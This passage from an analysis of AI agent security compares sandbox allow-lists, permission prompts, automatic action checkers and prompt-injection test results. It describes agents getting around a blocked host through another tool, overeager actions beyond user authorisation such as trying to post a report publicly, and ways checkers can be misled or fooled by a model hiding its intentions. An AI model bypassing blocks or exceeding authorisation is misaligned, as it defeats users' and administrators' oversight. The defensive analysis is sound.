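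This closes a gap that developers could easily miss, but it ties the search tools' access to the sandbox's. Developers can restrict the tools to fewer sites than the sandbox, but they can't give the tools more. If a developer wants the agent to search 30 news sites, the code in its sandbox can therefore reach all 30 as well. That is a drawback for an agent that reads widely and also handles confidential files.

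In Managed Agents, the developer must also allow connector traffic, either by listing each connector's host or by switching on access for all the connectors the agent uses. But in Cowork and Claude Code's cloud sessions, remote connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and doesn't need an entry on the allow list. A company could therefore set the sandbox's network access to "None" and still have a document leak through a connector that sends email.

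Docker's sandboxes have the same limitation with local connectors, which run on the host with the host's permissions. The network filter on ChatGPT Work's code probably doesn't cover its cloud browser either. Shlok describes the browser as a separate service next to the agent's VM, and Voorhees found that it prompts the user for site permissions by default.

The gaps matter most when the agent responds to a block by switching to another tool. Suppose the sandbox's filter blocks parts.example.com because an administrator doesn't want Claude to use that supplier. Claude's script receives an error, so Claude opens the site in the user's browser instead. If the administrator hasn't also blocked the site there, Claude gets around the decision without attacking any system. An error that names the blocked host helps with troubleshooting, but the agent can also use it to identify which site to try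 by another route.

A company's existing web filter can cover part of what Cowork's filter misses. Traffic from the browser and desktop programs comes from the user's computer, so filters on that computer or the office network still apply. They don't cover remote connectors or code running in a cloud session, because that traffic comes from Anthropic's servers. A company that wants to keep agents away from a site may have to block it in several places.

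### What the list costs

The INNOQ developer needed only 12 allow-list entries and rarely had to change them. This is plausible for programming, where an agent mostly contacts the same registries and the AI company's API. With this setup, the developer felt safe enough to let agents run long tasks without approving each step.

The developer gave up web search in the coding agents, because opening the proxy for it would have meant supervising them again. For questions that need current information, the developer uses a chatbot in the browser.

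Other users will find the list more troublesome. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains can take trial and error. Websites often redirect visitors to another address, and in OpenAI's hosted sandboxes each of those addresses needs its own entry. Some software also doesn't work well behind a proxy. For example, Bun, a tool for running and installing JavaScript programs, has known problems fetching packages in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

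Some products make a strict allow-list impractical. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes can run connectors as local programs, but this currently requires open network access. A developer who needs such a connector has to either give up the allow-list for the whole sandbox or run the connector elsewhere.

The record of refused requests is the natural place to look for addresses missing from the allow list, and the INNOQ developer uses it this way. But if a prompt injection makes the agent try to contact an attacker's server, that address appears in the same record as the legitimate ones. Someone who adds every blocked address to get a task working could let the agent reach the attacker's server.

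Ready-made lists save effort, but the vendor chooses the entries. Anthropic can change its set of package hosts for Managed Agents, so a host that a security team never reviewed could become available. Custom lists take work to maintain. Administrators of Claude Code's cloud sessions can share an environment with its own list, but they can't impose one list on every member's environments. In Cowork, a change to the network setting affects only new sessions, so an administrator who removes a dangerous address during an incident also has to end the sessions already running.

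For an agent with a narrow, repetitive job, these drawbacks are small compared with the protection. An hour spent finding a dozen addresses can prevent a misled script from sending a customer database to most of the internet. Allow-listing is harder to justify for an agent that researches new suppliers or plans trips, because nobody can list the sites in advance. A strict list would make such an agent nearly useless, and a long one would include many addresses where strangers can receive data.

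In that situation, it makes more sense to limit the data and credentials the agent has. For developers who need unrestricted networking, Anthropic recommends keeping confidential files and secrets away from the sandbox and granting only the credentials the task needs. The price-comparison work could be split between two agents. One with open web access and no company files would look for suppliers, and another with the purchasing records and three permitted hosts would compare their prices. A person should check the first agent's findings, which could contain a prompt injection, before passing them to the second.

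## Permission prompts and automatic checks

When an agent clicks in the user's own browser or on their desktop, no VM contains it and the sandbox's network filter doesn't cover its traffic. Lists of permitted sites and programs limit where it can go. Within those sites and programs, its actions are subject to softer safeguards: the user's answers to permission prompts, the model's training to resist prompt injection, and increasingly a second AI model that checks actions before they run.

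Permission prompts and automatic checks all rely on judgement, so they all fail some of the time. Most of their published failure rates come from coding and may not carry over to office work in a browser.

### What one approval covers

Suppose a user asks an agent to find toner for an office printer and put it in a shop's basket, so the user can order it later. The agent searches, filters the results, compares three cartridges, adds one to the basket and picks a delivery date. At the twentieth step, it presses a button labelled "Continue", which looks as harmless as every step before it. But the shop has the user's card on file, so the button places the order.

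Whether a prompt could prevent this purchase depends on what each approval covers:

| Approval covers | What the user sees | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| A program | One request to use the shop's app | It goes through |
| A site | One request to act on the shop's website | It goes through, unless a step falls under an exception |
| An action | Twenty requests | The user can refuse the last one, if they notice it |
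| A plan | The sites and steps, before work begins | The agent should ask before departing from the plan |

For screen control, Cowork requires approval for each program. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes narrower choices for websites, where a user can allow a single action or all actions on a site. Even with the broader permission, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. None of these exceptions covers the toner purchase, because the agent doesn't have to type a card number.

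A user who approves each action separately gets a chance to stop the order, but only after nineteen requests they should approve. Approving a plan that ends with a full basket rules the order out from the start, though Claude still has to recognise that pressing "Continue" departs from the plan.

Asking the user to approve the payment itself, as ChatGPT Wallet does, would work better because the user would answer one question about the step that costs money. However, a purchase made with a card already saved with the shop could bypass this approval.

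### Manual, automatic and skipped approval

Claude in Chrome has three modes:

- **Manual:** Claude proposes a plan, works within it once the user agrees, and stops again for sensitive steps. Anthropic also says that Claude asks before each action in this mode, so it is unclear how many prompts a user should expect.
- **Automatic:** Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks those it considers unsafe. It then looks for a safer way or asks the user.
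- **Skip:** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

In manual mode, the plan might stop the toner order. In automatic mode, the safety review could stop the order only if it recognised the last click as a purchase. Skip mode has neither the plan nor the safety review.

In every mode, Claude must not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, and it needs explicit permission to enter sensitive information. No automatic check runs in skip mode, so the ban on purchases there presumably depends on Claude's training.

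In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic had already made this change in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for it.

### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and later reported a figure of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of individual requests. Some probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger, but the gap still suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

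An experiment gives stronger evidence. A research company hired by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it missed, so letting either the checker or the testers veto a command would have raised the share blocked only slightly, to 89.6% (943 of 1,053).

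The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. These caveats cast less doubt on the decline over a session, which is a bad sign for a user who has to catch a problem at the twentieth step of an order.

Users who tire of prompts also switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

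A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because commands can run inside it without approval. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, prompts fell by 84%. The remaining prompts mostly concern steps that cross the sandbox's boundary and deserve attention. Sandboxing isn't available in the user's browser or on the desktop, where no boundary separates routine steps from risky ones.

Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, yet they also interrupt Claude more often. They have shifted from checking each step to watching the overall direction of the work, and they intervene when it goes wrong. This approach suits a developer who can follow what the agent is doing. It would be less useful for the toner order, because the work looks right until the order has gone through.

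A prompt also can't protect against anything that happens before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the code was in the settings of a project the user had downloaded. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user says they trust the folder.

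### How an automatic checker works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how a second model takes over the user's job of approving actions:

1. Tools that can only read, and edits inside the project folder, skip the checker.
2. For every other action, the checking model gives a quick verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If that verdict is to block, the model examines the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
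4. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The checker reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations, which might lead the checker to approve a harmful action, and the tools' results, which might contain a prompt injection. If Claude tries to follow a web page's instruction to send a password file to a stranger, the checker sees only that Claude is about to send a file the user didn't ask it to send. A separate scanner adds a warning to suspicious results before Claude reads them.

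This design works better for commands than for clicks. A connector call named "create_order", with an item and a price, makes its effect clear, but a click on "ref_3" or at (512, 300) doesn't. To judge the last step of the toner order, a checker would also have to see the page, where text written by the shop or an attacker could influence its decision. Automatic checking therefore becomes harder as the agent falls back towards screen control, where it has the fewest other limits.

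### What a 17% miss rate means

Anthropic tested this checker on three sets of actions. The checker blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

At that rate, about 830 of every 1,000 overeager actions would be blocked and 170 would be carried out. The estimate is rough, because the 17% represents only about nine actions out of 52. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, or 90 to 300 actions in 1,000.

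How often the agent is overeager matters just as much. If one action in 1,000 were overeager (an invented figure), a million actions would include 1,000 overeager ones, and the checker would miss 170 of them. It would also block about 4,000 harmless actions, so about five in six of its blocks would be false alarms.

A false alarm is usually a minor problem, since Claude can try another way. But if a person had to review each one, they would soon go back to approving almost everything. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra can also pause or end harmless work. Users of ChatGPT and Codex then review the flagged action, while a task that runs through the API stops.

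In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

Vague instructions make the miss rate much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test whose tasks put authorised targets next to unauthorised ones. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. This is partly because some kinds of action skip the checker, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds it reviews. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary sessions. They suggest that users can help the checker catch more unauthorised actions by saying exactly what the agent may change.

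Anthropic has since strengthened the checker with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks on it. After Anthropic gave the checker more information about the project it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic.

### Prompt injection tests in each tier

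Automatic checks have fewer attacks to catch if the model itself ignores malicious instructions. Developers train models to do this by attacking them and using the successful attacks as training examples. OpenAI argues that human attackers alone can't produce enough examples or enough variety.

Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can adapt to the model's responses. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5% to 6% with 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because Claude models had nearly reached its limit, according to TechFeed. The new test, developed with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States, has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control, and uses 1,130 attacks that work in many situations.

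Several other results cover individual tiers. VentureBeat took figures for coding and screen control from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic tested Claude's browser extension against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a newer browser result.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, compared Claude and OpenAI models at Anthropic's request in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using tools that returned text and a browser that the agent operated through screenshots.

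| What the agent used | Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and screen | Claude Opus 5 | New Gray Swan test | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
| Coding tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Browser | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Browser | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
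| Screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 200 attempts | 17.8% on the first, 78.6% by the last, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Text tools and browser | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Trajectory Labs | 0.09% on average, or 0% with auto mode |
| Text tools and browser | GPT-5.6 Sol | Trajectory Labs | 19.03%, or 5.83% with Auto-review |

Auto-review is OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. The attacks in the last two rows were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, which, if anything, should have made them more dangerous to Claude models than to OpenAI's. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

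Repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate most for screen control. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 17.8% of the time, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25. But Opus 4.6 still resisted about a fifth of the time after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others.

### Can these figures rank the tiers?

The figures give some support for putting screen control last. Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment but often did when it used the screen. More attacks also succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it worked through browser screenshots than when its tools returned text. Reading a page from an image may make a model easier to mislead.

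These results don't support the full order of connector, browser and screen. Coding in a restricted environment differs from reading a stranger's email through a connector. The browser rates for Opus 4.5 are the share of all attacks that worked, whereas the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 measures how often an attacker got through at least once in 200 attempts, so 1.4% and 78.6% can't be compared directly.

Newer models may also have closed much of the gap. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection in coding, screen control and browser use. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

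A success rate also doesn't measure damage. Even if every tier had the same rate, the lower tiers would be riskier because they give a misled agent access to more.

### OpenAI's claim of a perfect record

Auto-review is a separate agent that judges Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

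When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work in July 2026, it said that Auto-review had blocked 100% of attempts to extract protected data during red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. These included attacks that the reviewing model hadn't been trained on. No independent party had verified the figure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

A result of 100% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If testers made 20 attempts and all failed, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If 1,000 attempts all failed, it would probably be below 0.3%. It also matters whether the testers could adapt their attacks after each failure.

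OpenAI's own researchers had been more cautious in April. In their tests, Auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases and 90.3% of overeager actions, but human and automated red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

In Trajectory Labs' test, 42 of 720 attacks (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review switched on. The test used a version available about a week after OpenAI made its claim. The attacks also included fraud and phishing, so both results could be correct. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the comparison, and that version may do better. The 100% claim is therefore best read as a good result on one kind of attack, under conditions that OpenAI chose.

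### Relying on checks without isolation

The best argument for relying on automatic checks in the browser and on the desktop is that the realistic alternative is approval by a tired user. Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, which may explain part of the difference.

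A checker can also catch misuse of access that isolation allows. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. This would have given more people access to the report without a new decision from the user, but the checker in auto mode blocked it and asked the user what to do. A VM with access to that site would have let the report through.

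The main argument against automatic checks is that nothing limits the damage when the checker misses an attack. An attacker can also keep trying until one succeeds. A checker that compares actions with the user's wishes doesn't protect a user who has pasted in the attacker's instructions, as happened in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

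In their advice on coding, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats its checker as a replacement for isolation. OpenAI requires Codex to run in a sandbox on its staff's computers and restricts Codex's network access. It calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because Auto-review doesn't loosen the sandbox's limits. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

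Users of Claude in Chrome can't follow that advice, because the agent works in their own signed-in browser even when its actions are approved automatically. Anthropic says outside experts also tested the safety check in Chrome, but the company's detailed figures are for Claude Code. The evidence for automatic approval is therefore weakest for Chrome, where the agent is least isolated.

Relying on the checker alone seems reasonable for work that is easy to undo, such as drafting a document or sorting search results. For payments, messages and deletions, users should add a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For example, they could remove their saved card from the shop before asking the agent to buy the toner, so that the order couldn't go through without a card number being entered.
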